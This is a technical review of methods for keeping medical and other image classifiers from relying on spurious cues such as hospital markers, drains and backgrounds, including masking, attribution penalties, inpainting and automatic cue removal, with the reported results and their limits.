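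People also disagree about what counts as lung. *Calibrated bagging deep learning for image semantic segmentation* uses a collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which the outlines include most of the heart, because cloudy patches behind it may help show how severe the infection is. Other outlines may stop at the heart's edge. If the positive images follow one convention and the negative images the other, a classifier can infer the diagnosis from the outline. Teixeira and colleagues took some of their training outlines from this collection and the rest from three others. Their use of a single U-Net and hand corrections should have made the outlines more alike, but did not guarantee it.

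A generous region keeps nearly all of what radiologists mark on a chest X-ray. Chapagai and colleagues stretched a boundary around both lungs and the heart, extended it slightly below the lungs, and widened it by 2.5% of the image size. They then compared this region with radiologists' marks from three collections. On average, it contained 99.0% of the marked pixels in 827 outlines from CheXpert, 98.0% in 1,660 boxes from a Vietnamese collection, and 96.3% in 188 boxes from the NIH. The NIH figure is lower because some of those boxes extended over the chest wall.

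They used the region to assess attribution maps and did not train a classifier on it. If used as a mask, the region would hide the corners where side markers usually appear, but drains, pacemaker wires and the scanner's contrast would stay visible. The radiologists' marks cover only signs that radiologists know and chose to mark, so the figures can't rule out useful signs elsewhere.

A tighter mask hides more of the wires, but a mask that removes part of the disease can create a shortcut. Suppose that contrast agrees with the label in 80% of cases and the sign of disease in 85%, and that there is no marker. With the full image, the best classifier follows the sign and is right for 85% of patients at any hospital. If a tight mask cuts off the edges of the lungs, and the part of the sign that remains is right in only 75% of cases, the sign's weight falls from 1.73 to 1.10. Contrast has a weight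 of 1.39, so the best classifier for the masked images follows contrast instead. It is right for 80% of patients at the hospital that supplied the training images, and a developer might well accept that small loss in order to remove a shortcut. At a hospital where contrast is unrelated to the disease, it is right for only 50%.

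## Can a network be trained to ignore a region it still sees?

Input masking requires a reliable mask for every new image, so researchers have also tried using masks only during training. The classifier always receives whole images, but during training an extra loss term penalizes it for using anything outside the region of interest.

Penalizing the network for using a region also avoids the artificial outline that deleting the region would put into the image, and it tolerates errors in the mask better. If a mask wrongly excludes part of a lung, the network can still use that part when it improves the predictions enough. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) preferred a penalty for this reason in *Right for the Right Reasons*, since even masks drawn by people can be imprecise. But the spurious feature stays in the image, so the method's success depends on how well the penalty measures the network's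 use of that feature.

### Penalising the gradient

Ross and colleagues measured reliance on a pixel by the input gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel becomes slightly brighter. For one image, their loss is

loss = −Σₖ *y*ₖ log *p*ₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ [(1 − *m*ᵢ) ∂(Σₖ log *p*ₖ)/∂*x*ᵢ]² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

The first term is cross-entropy, where *y*ₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and *p*ₖ is the network's probability for class *k*. The second term is the attribution penalty. The mask value *m*ᵢ is 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 outside, so the term penalizes only gradients with respect to pixels outside the region. The third term discourages large weights θⱼ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The loss doesn't reward large gradients inside the region, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

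With two classes, the gradient in the penalty equals (1 − 2*p*) times the gradient of the log-odds, where *p* is the predicted probability of one class. The penalty is therefore zero when the network is undecided (*p* = 0.5) and almost at full strength when *p* is 0.99. A network can lower it by ignoring the background or by becoming less confident.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network got 99.6% of the training images right but 55% of the test images. The same network reached 96% on ordinary digits, and penalising its sensitivity to the squares restored its test accuracy to that level. The conditions suited the method because the masks marked the shortcut exactly.

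Only some of the training images need masks. In a toy problem that two rules solved equally well, masks for about 5% of the training images were enough to make the network switch rules. When every training batch included some of the images with masks, 0.2% was enough.

Choosing λ₁ is harder, because a network that uses the shortcut may score better on held-out images that contain it. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

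Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, applied the idea to medical scans. Their network has one output for disease, *ŷ*₁, and one for its absence, *ŷ*₀, and their preferred loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ ‖(1 − *m*) · ∂|*ŷ*₁ − *ŷ*₀|/∂*x*‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels, and λ, which later work added, sets the penalty's strength. A simpler version penalises the gradient of *ŷ*₁ alone. Using the difference makes sense because a background change that raises both outputs equally doesn't affect the diagnosis.

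The experiment used only 64 or 128 training images at a time. With the penalty, the average AUC over 20 runs rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs. The experiment also didn't test the networks on images from a new hospital, so even a clear gain would not have shown that the penalty prevents shortcuts.

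### Matching the activations

Several of the same researchers then ran a more demanding test. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared both gradient penalties with a new method, ActDiff. It makes a second version of each training image by shuffling the pixels outside the region,

*x*′ = *x* · *m* + shuffle(*x*) · (1 − *m*),

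and penalises the distance between the network's activations for the two versions:

loss = cross-entropy + λ ‖*o*(*x*′) − *o*(*x*)‖₂.

Here *o*(*x*) is the list of numbers that a late layer produces for the image *x*. If the lists for both versions of the image are identical, everything after that layer must produce the same output for both. Comparing the lists tests the effect of a large change to the background, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny one. However, shuffling preserves the background's overall brightness and contrast, so the network can still use those without penalty.

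A related adversarial method trains a second network to predict from the classifier's activations whether the image was masked, and trains the classifier to make that prediction impossible. As a control, Viviano and colleagues also trained a network on the shuffled images alone and tested it on whole ones.

### Better scores without better maps

The first task used artificial pictures, which the network had to classify by whether they showed one cross or two. In the training images, a small box was always at the bottom left when there was one cross and at the bottom right when there were two. In the test images, the box was on the opposite side.

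The ordinary network had an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of test images from opposite classes the wrong way round. The network trained with simple masking generalised well because it had no chance to learn about the box. The networks trained with ActDiff and the adversarial method also learned to count crosses. The two gradient penalties kept networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and these networks never reached the best scores. Networks that generalised better on this task also tended to have attribution maps that matched the crosses more closely.

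The other two tasks used real X-rays. One was to detect an enlarged heart in images from PadChest and the NIH. In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 90% of the others from the NIH. The test set reversed these proportions, so a classifier that detected only the source would have an AUC of 0.10. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image.

In the second task, pneumonia was correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam in the training set, and the test set again reversed the correlation. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. Neither task was an external test, since the training and test images came from the same collections.

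Viviano and colleagues scored each attribution map by keeping as many of its brightest pixels as the mask contained. They then divided the area shared by those pixels and the mask by the total area covered by either. The overlap scores below are for networks trained with the shortcut. The "balanced" columns show the AUC when neither the training nor the test data contained the shortcut.

| Average of ten runs | Hospital task, reversed AUC | Hospital task, balanced AUC | Hospital task, map overlap | View task, reversed AUC | View task, balanced AUC | View task, map overlap |
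|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

ActDiff raised the AUC on the view task from 0.20 to 0.68, although its maps overlapped less with the signs of pneumonia than the ordinary network's did. On the hospital task, masked training had the highest AUC, but its maps overlapped much less than those of ActDiff or GradMask. Across all the runs on real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no clear relation between map quality and AUC.

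The gains on the hospital task are small compared with the variation between runs. Ross and colleagues' method didn't help on either task. This may not be a fair test of the method, because the formula Viviano and colleagues give for it squares the log-probabilities before taking the gradient instead of squaring the gradient.

The methods also hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On balanced data, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the hospital task, and masked training lowered performance on the view task to chance. The results may even be too favourable, because Viviano and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using validation images in which the shortcut was reversed. A developer with enough such images could add them to the training data instead.

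Even if a penalty moves the bright areas of an attribution map from the shoulders to the lungs, the classifier may still fail at another hospital. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to one part of the image. A difference in contrast, for example, affects the lungs as much as the corners. They also note that a filter learned inside the region can respond to similar patterns outside it, which may be why masked training left so much attribution in the background.

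But the maps may be wrong. The overlap scores in the table come from integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Masked training improved the maps on both X-ray tasks by this measure, but it made them worse by two other measures, plain input gradients and the effect of blacking out squares of the image.

The overlap scores are also hard to interpret. If a mask covers a fraction *f* of the picture, a random map will score about *f*/(2 − *f*), or about 0.05 when the mask covers a tenth of the picture. If the pneumonia boxes were about that size, most of the overlap scores on the view task would be no better than random, and differences between them would mean little. On the hospital task, a map could fit the circle well without highlighting the heart.

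The experiments are therefore good evidence against using such maps to check whether training has worked. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't matter where in the image a network gets its information, because better maps went with better generalisation when the shortcut had a definite location, as in the pictures of crosses.

### Flat at the training images

A network can also satisfy a gradient penalty while still using the shortcut. Suppose the corner of the image has a brightness of 0.2 at one hospital and 0.8 at the other. The network could output one value for every brightness below 0.5 and a higher value for every brightness above it. The gradient is zero at both 0.2 and 0.8, so there is no penalty, yet the network separates the hospitals perfectly.

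In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues argued that gradient penalties need strong smoothing to make a network ignore a region. A smooth function can't change abruptly between two training images, but smoothing usually affects every input, so it also makes the network less sensitive to the disease.

They prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits smooth curves to data. Even if the curve is flat in the irrelevant direction at every training point, it can still change between those points, by an amount that shrinks only as the whole curve becomes smoother. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but a small network behaved the same way in a two-dimensional example. Its boundary between the classes didn't depend on the irrelevant input near each training point, but it curved between points until a strong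 penalty on the weights straightened it.

Their alternative is to change the background during training and require the right answer anyway:

loss = ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α max ℓ(*f*(*x* + ε · (1 − *m*)), *y*).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, *f*(*x*) is the network's output, and α sets the weight of the second term. The maximum is over all changes ε that alter no pixel by more than κ. In the example above, a κ of 0.6 would be large enough for the software to turn one hospital's corner into the other's and expose the jump, but a κ of 0.1 would be too small.

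There are too many possible background changes to test them all, so the software either searches step by step for a harmful one or calculates a limit on how much any of them could affect the output. To calculate the limit, suppose a background pixel can range from 0.3 to 0.7 and has a weight of 2. Its contribution then ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. Passing such ranges through every layer gives a guaranteed limit on the effect, but this works well only for small networks.

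Heo and colleagues compared the methods on images of digits that also contained a misleading pattern, on images of healthy and diseased leaves, and on skin photographs. In the skin photographs, about half of the harmless lesions, but none of the cancers, had a coloured patch beside them.

| Worst-group accuracy | Digits | Leaves | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
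| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The combination did far better on the digits than either method alone, probably because half of each picture was irrelevant. Heo and colleagues use a linear model to show why the simplest variant, which adds random noise, has trouble with a large background. Suppose *D* background pixels all equal the label, and one relevant pixel equals the label plus noise with variance 1/*K*. After training, the relevant pixel's weight is *K*/(*D* + *K*). With *K* = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one background pixel but 0.01 for a thousand, because independent noise in many pixels averages out. A 224 by 224 X-ray has about 50,000 pixels, many of them outside the lungs.

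The gains in worst-group accuracy on the skin data are less encouraging than they look in the table, because much of the improvement came from calling more lesions harmless. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The average of the two, which measures how well the network separates cancers from harmless lesions when there is no patch, fell from 67.8% to 65.2%. The combined method raised this average only to 70.0%, and its network still missed more cancers than the ordinary one.

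The leaf experiment also did not test performance outside the laboratory, where the network was meant to be used. Its test photographs were laboratory ones with the background replaced by an average colour.

### ISNet at other hospitals

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, tested an attribution penalty on external X-rays. Their method, ISNet, uses layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gradients. This technique starts with the score for one class and divides it backwards through the network, according to how much each unit contributed:

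*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ/*z*ₖ) *R*ₖ.

*R*ₖ is the relevance of unit *k*, *z*ₖ is its total input, and *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ is the part of that input from unit *j*. If *z*ₖ is 10 and two units supplied 7 and 3 of it, they get 70% and 30% of *R*ₖ. At the end, every pixel has a share of the relevance.

The ISNet loss is (1 − *P*) times the cross-entropy plus *P* times a penalty on the map, where *P* is between 0 and 1. The main part of the penalty divides the background's relevance by the average relevance of the region of interest, then pools the result into a score *r*, giving more weight to the strongest background areas. With the usual settings, this penalty is ln(1 + *r*). Because *r* is a ratio, the network can't reduce it by becoming less sensitive everywhere, a side effect that Heo and colleagues observed with gradient penalties.

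ISNet also needs a map for every class. If the loss covered only the map for COVID-19, the network could use a hospital marker to lower the scores for pneumonia and normal lungs, and COVID-19 would still get the highest score. The extra maps slow training, but the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Bassi and colleagues added a circle, triangle or square to the background of each training photograph, depending on the dog's breed. When they switched the shapes in the test images, the ordinary network's F1 score fell from 0.926 to 0.071, and the score of a network trained with the penalty of Ross and colleagues fell from 0.851 to 0.299. ISNet scored 0.548 before and after the switch, almost the same as an ordinary network trained without the shapes (0.556).

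The external tests used networks trained to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, and to detect tuberculosis. In the tuberculosis data, all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the healthy ones from another.

| External test | COVID-19 task, mean F1 | COVID-19 task, mean AUC | Tuberculosis, mean F1 | Tuberculosis, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
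| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Input masking | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.809 |

ISNet did best on both tasks by a wide margin. On tuberculosis images from the same sources as the training data, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary network (0.974 against more than 0.985), as one would expect if it had given up a shortcut. These results are much better evidence for an attribution penalty than a cleaner map would be, although they were reported by the method's developers and cover only one external dataset per task.

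It is less clear that ISNet did better because it ignored the background. Input masking removes the background completely, yet the masked classifier scored far lower, and on tuberculosis its F1 score was hardly better than the ordinary network's. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the masked classifier may have used the shape of the lungs, which would be a case of mask leakage. The penalty may also have improved training in some way unrelated to the background. Testing ISNet with masks that cover random parts of the image would help distinguish these explanations.

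In one study, the F1 score of a classifier trained on masked X-rays fell from 0.645 to 0.217 when it was given whole ones. Viviano and colleagues found that networks trained on masked images could sometimes handle whole ones, perhaps because shuffled pixels resemble a real background more than a uniform fill does. The two studies also used different tasks, so the fill may not fully explain the difference.

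Another comparison from the same study shows the danger of training on an attribution map. A method called GAIN penalises Grad-CAM maps, a popular kind of attribution map, when they extend beyond the region. In the dog experiment, the score of a network trained with an extended version of GAIN still fell from 0.935 to 0.100 when the shapes switched. Bassi and colleagues explain that such training can produce maps with a clean background while the background still determines the answer. The same caution applies to ISNet's relevance maps because its loss directly rewards clean ones, so its stable score with switched shapes is better evidence that it ignores the background.

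### Copying the features of a masked photograph

In photographs, a network can learn to ignore the background from a modest number of masks. Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues, in *Causal Feature Alignment*, first train an ordinary network. They then make a copy and retrain it so that its features for a whole photograph match those the original network produces for the object on a black background. The loss is

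loss = 1 − (*a* · *b*)/(‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖) + λ × cross-entropy,

where *a* is the copy's feature list for the whole photograph and *b* is the original's list for the object alone. The first part is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. ActDiff is similar, but it takes both lists from the network in training, so that network can also reduce the distance by making its features less informative. Here *b* stays fixed, and so does the last layer, which turns features into answers.

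With masks for about 20% of the training photographs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 93.0%. Published figures for ordinary training range from 72.6% to 85.5%, so the gain could be as little as 7.5 percentage points. Fewer than 1% of the annotated photographs came from the rarest group, so the method does not need many exceptions to the shortcut. Accuracy was also about 93% on birds pasted onto new backgrounds such as mountains and dams.

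The masks took little effort to make. A general-purpose segmentation model proposed several outlines for each photograph, and software recommended one. On Waterbirds, reviewers accepted the recommendation 96% of the time.

On the nine ImageNet classes, the method raised accuracy with random backgrounds from 72.2% to 78.4% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photographs. The original network recognised 85.2% of the objects on a black background, so the copy had not completely learned to ignore random backgrounds. Venkataramani and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the spurious feature and the object are in different places, and that it can't easily handle brightness or colour saturation.

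### Learning to outline the lesion

Masks can also serve as a second set of answers. The network learns to classify the image and outline the lesion at the same time, in the hope that it will then base the diagnosis on the lesion. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, tested this on breast ultrasound scans, skin photographs and X-rays of collapsed lungs. They trained a vision transformer with the loss

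loss = cross-entropy for the diagnosis + λ(Dice loss + cross-entropy for the outline),

where the Dice loss falls as the predicted outline overlaps more with the true one.

To see which part of the image the diagnosis drew on, the researchers found the patch whose features were most similar to the class token, the summary from which the network makes its diagnosis. On average, this patch lay inside a box around the lesion 16.8% of the time with ordinary training and 17.2% of the time when the network also learned to draw outlines. With outline training, the share rose from 7.1% to 12.8% for breast scans and from 4.0% to 12.1% for collapsed lungs, but fell from 39.3% to 26.8% for skin images.

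The skin result is the most informative because the network outlined the lesions very well (Dice coefficient 0.934). Learning to locate a lesion doesn't ensure that a network uses it for the diagnosis. Other changes had a larger effect. A medical model trained on images and text averaged 41.0% after further training, and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 68.5% without masks in training.

Bai and colleagues say this reduces reliance on shortcuts, but they tested only on images from the same datasets. Their measure also has the weakness of other attribution maps, since a patch can resemble the summary without influencing it much.

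Bassi and colleagues tested a network that had learned to outline the lungs and classify the image together. On external X-rays, its F1 score on the COVID-19 task was 0.374, well below the ordinary network's 0.546. They suggest that such a network can use the lungs to draw the outline and the background to make the diagnosis.

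## Can the spurious feature itself be removed?

Researchers can remove only the spurious feature and keep the rest of the image, instead of masking everything outside the region of interest. This keeps the context that a tight mask cuts off, and it can also remove spurious features inside the region, such as a drain that crosses the lung. But a person or a program has to find the feature in every image, and the network may then rely on a different spurious feature.

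### Removing a known cue

One known cue, which Heo and colleagues also tested, is a coloured patch that appears beside many harmless lesions but no cancers. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) removed this patch, an oval chart for calibrating colours, from 8,973 photographs in the ISIC Archive.

Covering these patches with black would not help, because a black oval would appear only beside harmless lesions and predict the label just as well. Cropping avoids this if every image gets the same crop, but it works only for cues near the edge and may cut off part of a large lesion. Inpainting replaces the patch with plausible skin.

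Nauta and colleagues trained an inpainting network to fill random ovals in images without patches. They also enlarged the masks that marked the real patches, because the network might otherwise have used a leftover rim of colour to paint the patch back in. They then tested an ordinary classifier by removing patches from images of harmless lesions and pasting patches into 361 images of cancers. Finally, they retrained the classifier after inpainting every patch in the training set.

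| Share of images classified correctly | Ordinary classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless lesions with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Cancers without a patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch added | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Removing the patch raised the ordinary classifier's estimate of cancer for 99.7% of the harmless lesions, by 0.27 on average. Adding a patch was more harmful, causing the classifier to miss about four in five cancers.

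After retraining, removing a patch from an image had almost no effect on the classifier, but adding one still made it miss nearly half the cancers. Inpainting the same spots had little effect, so the added patches were not covering anything important. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier was unreliable on patches because it had not been trained on any. Its overall performance on images without patches hardly changed, so losing the shortcut did not make it better at recognising cancer.

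A network may learn to ignore a cue more reliably if the cue appears with every label during training. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with watermarks. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test photographs lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Even CLIP recognised 12 to 16 percentage points more of the cartons when they had the watermark. Retraining a ResNet-50's last layer on photographs with watermarks added at random reduced the overall loss of accuracy from 25.4 points to 5.8.

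Inpainting can also leave a new cue. In the skin data, only the harmless lesions had patches to remove, so a classifier could learn that traces of inpainting mean "harmless". Nauta and colleagues saw little sign of this, but warn that a more sophisticated classifier might learn this cue. Inpainting random spots in other images would make such traces useless for telling the lesions apart.

### Edits by generative models

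Drains and pacemaker wires are harder to cut out cleanly than a patch on the skin. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes a way to add or remove them with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise in many small steps. The method adds noise to an X-ray for 160 of 400 steps, which destroys fine detail but keeps the general layout. It then removes the noise while a classifier trained to recognise the cue steers the image towards showing or omitting it. A penalty on pixel differences keeps the result close to the original.

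The method covers pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and rulers in skin photographs. Researchers can run a diagnostic network on the original and edited versions of an image and compare its predictions, the direct test that the studies of chest drains lacked. But if the steering classifier has learned to associate pacemakers with large hearts, for instance, the edit could change the heart as well. The edits DeGrave and colleagues made with a GAN had the same problem.

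Generated edits can also fail to change the cue. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), language models compared images a network misclassified with images it classified confidently and correctly, and proposed cues that might explain the difference. A text-guided editor changed the suspected cue, and another model checked the edit. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.1% with ordinary training, 80.0% with generated edits, and 94.0% with exact edits, in which software pasted the bird onto a new background.

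The generated edits almost never damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the check switched the background to the other type. In recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 42.8% with generated edits and 44.8% without. The software had identified gender as the cue but could not produce usable edits of it.

### Cues that software finds

Some methods don't need anyone to name the cue. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, hide whatever the network already uses:

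1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Make an attribution map of each training image for the network's most probable answer.
3. Black out the pixels that contributed most.
4. Train the network on the blacked-out images for one epoch, which is a single pass through the data.

If *A* is the map and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its values, the new image is

*x*′ = *x* · [*A* ≤ μ + 2σ],

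where the bracket is 1 for pixels that meet the condition and 0 for the others. The last step uses a low learning rate, because with a higher rate or more epochs the network forgot what it had learned before.

MaskTune removes a shortcut only if the network learned the shortcut first, and it has no way to check this. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept that it may also hide genuine features, but argue that a network that can draw on more features should cope better when some are missing. However, if a network already recognises waterbirds by the bird, step 3 hides the bird and step 4 trains the network to label a picture of water "waterbird", whereas Chang and colleagues gave such pictures the opposite label.

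A cautious variant keeps the original network too. It multiplies the two networks' probabilities for a class and makes no prediction if the product is too low. If one network relied on drains and the other on the lungs, their predictions might differ for a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain. A doctor could then look at the X-ray. This variant doesn't assume that the first feature is spurious, but Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested it only on ordinary image collections without a planted shortcut.

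Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, assume that shortcuts are smaller and more local than real signs. They put an editing network, the lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens makes a map *A* of where to edit, another makes replacement pixels *R*, and together they turn the image *I* into

*I*′ = *A* · *R* + (1 − *A*) · *I*.

The classifier trains to lower its cross-entropy loss, while the lens trains to raise it. The lens can change a fraction ρ of the image freely but pays a penalty for changing more:

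penalty = max(ρ, average of *A*) − ρ.

The lens therefore does best by editing the small areas that the classifier depends on most. At first, training cycled because the classifier stopped using a shortcut once the lens removed it, and the lens then stopped removing it. Giving the classifier both the edited and unedited copies of each image reduced this problem.

In one test, the best ρ was 2.5%, about the share of the image that the cue covered. Müller and colleagues found this value by testing on clean images, which developers may not have. In a 224 by 224 X-ray, 2.5% of the pixels would make a square about 35 pixels wide. A lung nodule could easily fit in that area, so a lens with that allowance could erase a small sign of disease as well as a printed letter.

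Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, mask the network's features instead of the image. At several layers, a small additional network marks each position in the feature grid as 1 (keep) or 0 (delete). The classifier combines the remaining features from these layers and bases its answer on them. It needs only the class labels for training, with the loss

loss = Σ cross-entropy + 6 Σ (*r* − τ)²,

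where each sum runs over the masked layers and *r* is the share of positions that a mask keeps. The target τ starts at 100% and falls during training, for example to 25% or 35%. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network that can keep only some positions will choose those whose features generalise best.

| Test | Method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
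| Celebrities' hair colour, worst group | MaskTune | 47.2% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds (corrected), worst group | MaskTune | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | MaskTune | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| Coloured dot, clean test images | Lens | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Logo, clean test images | Lens | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Watermark, clean test images | Lens | 52.4% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds with exceptions, worst group | AIM | 81.6% | 92.7% |
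| Waterbirds without exceptions, worst group | AIM | 39.6% | 78.1% |

The AIM figures are for the best of four settings in each test, although the worst setting also improved on ordinary training.

MaskTune's large gain on hair colour came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3%. Its other gains are smaller. For the nine ImageNet classes, moving objects from same-class to random backgrounds lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 14.2 points and the MaskTune network's by 12.5, so most of the reliance on backgrounds remained.

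Before testing on Waterbirds, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected mislabelled species and removed pictures with extra birds in the background. Their ordinary network then had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with a published 60%. Cleaning the data may therefore have helped more than MaskTune did, although differences in training could explain part of the gap.

The lens recovered most of the accuracy lost to a small dot or logo, but much less when a watermark covered the whole picture. In COVID-19 X-rays, it erased printed text, and the areas highlighted in the attribution maps shifted from the corners towards the lungs. Müller and colleagues had no X-rays free of shortcuts, so they could not measure whether the diagnoses improved.

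A similar method failed in Alavi's experiments. An editing network proposed changes, and CLIP was supposed to reject those that damaged the object. But the network painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of these edits. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.2%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

AIM's largest gain came when every training bird was in its usual habitat. In such data, the bird and the background predict the label equally well, so the gain must come from something other than the labels. The bird is compact enough to fit within the area the mask may keep, and the network had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet. The limit on area makes the background harder to keep because it is spread out. A side marker on an X-ray would fit easily, and AIM might well keep it. AIM is therefore best suited to spread-out shortcuts and the lens to small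 ones, and developers would need to know which kind their data contains.

Alshami and colleagues also claim that the masks show what causes the network's answer, but the evidence is mixed. With one setting, worst-group accuracy on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions rose from 39.6% to 77.1%, while the share of attribution on the bird stayed at 57.2%. As with late masking, features at the bird's position can already contain information from the background. Alshami and colleagues did not test the method on medical images.

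### When there are several cues

A method that removes one cue can make a network rely more on another. Li and colleagues call this the Whac-A-Mole problem, after the game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built a dataset called UrbanCars to test for it. Each picture shows a car in the middle, a background, and an object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car 95% of the time. The two cues are independent given the label, so both mislead in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

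The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost on each kind of exception, compared with its accuracy on the same mix of pictures as in training.

| Training | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
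| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| JTT, first network trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO gives more weight to the groups of images with the highest loss. When it had labels only for the background, the drop in accuracy from misleading objects more than doubled. When it had labels only for the object, the drop from misleading backgrounds also more than doubled. In both cases, though, accuracy on images where both cues were misleading rose from about 28% to about 40%. Correcting for one cue therefore helped on the hardest images but hurt on some of the easier ones.

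JTT tries to work without cue labels. It trains a first network briefly and gives more weight to the images that network gets wrong. After one epoch, the first network mostly followed the background, while after two it followed the object about as much. So the length of the first training run determined which cue JTT reduced and which it made worse. This is also a problem for MaskTune's assumption, because "the first feature learned" may depend on when training stops.

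Li and colleagues' own remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, makes edited pictures for each known cue and trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. The method reduced reliance on both cues, but it requires someone to know them in advance.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points in models trained with altered textures or backgrounds, compared with 30 points in models trained without them. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs.

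Alavi explains the effect with a linear model that weights cues by their log-odds, as in the earlier examples. Suppose an X-ray's side marker agrees with the label in 90% of training images (weight 2.20), its contrast in 80% (1.39), and the sign of disease in 85% (1.73). For a patient whose marker is misleading but whose contrast and sign of disease point to the right answer, the total in favour of that answer is 1.73 + 1.39 − 2.20, or about 0.9, so the classifier is correct. Contrast is also a spurious feature, but here it offsets the marker, so if researchers remove its effect, the total falls to about −0.5 and the classifier is wrong.

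Removing the marker instead would leave a total of at least 1.73 − 1.39, or about 0.3, whenever the sign of disease is right. In this model, researchers therefore don't have to remove every cue. They can remove the strongest first and stop once the sign of disease outweighs the remaining cues combined. Removing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in other groups. Alavi discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs, and the model assumes independent cues, so the experiments on images matter more.

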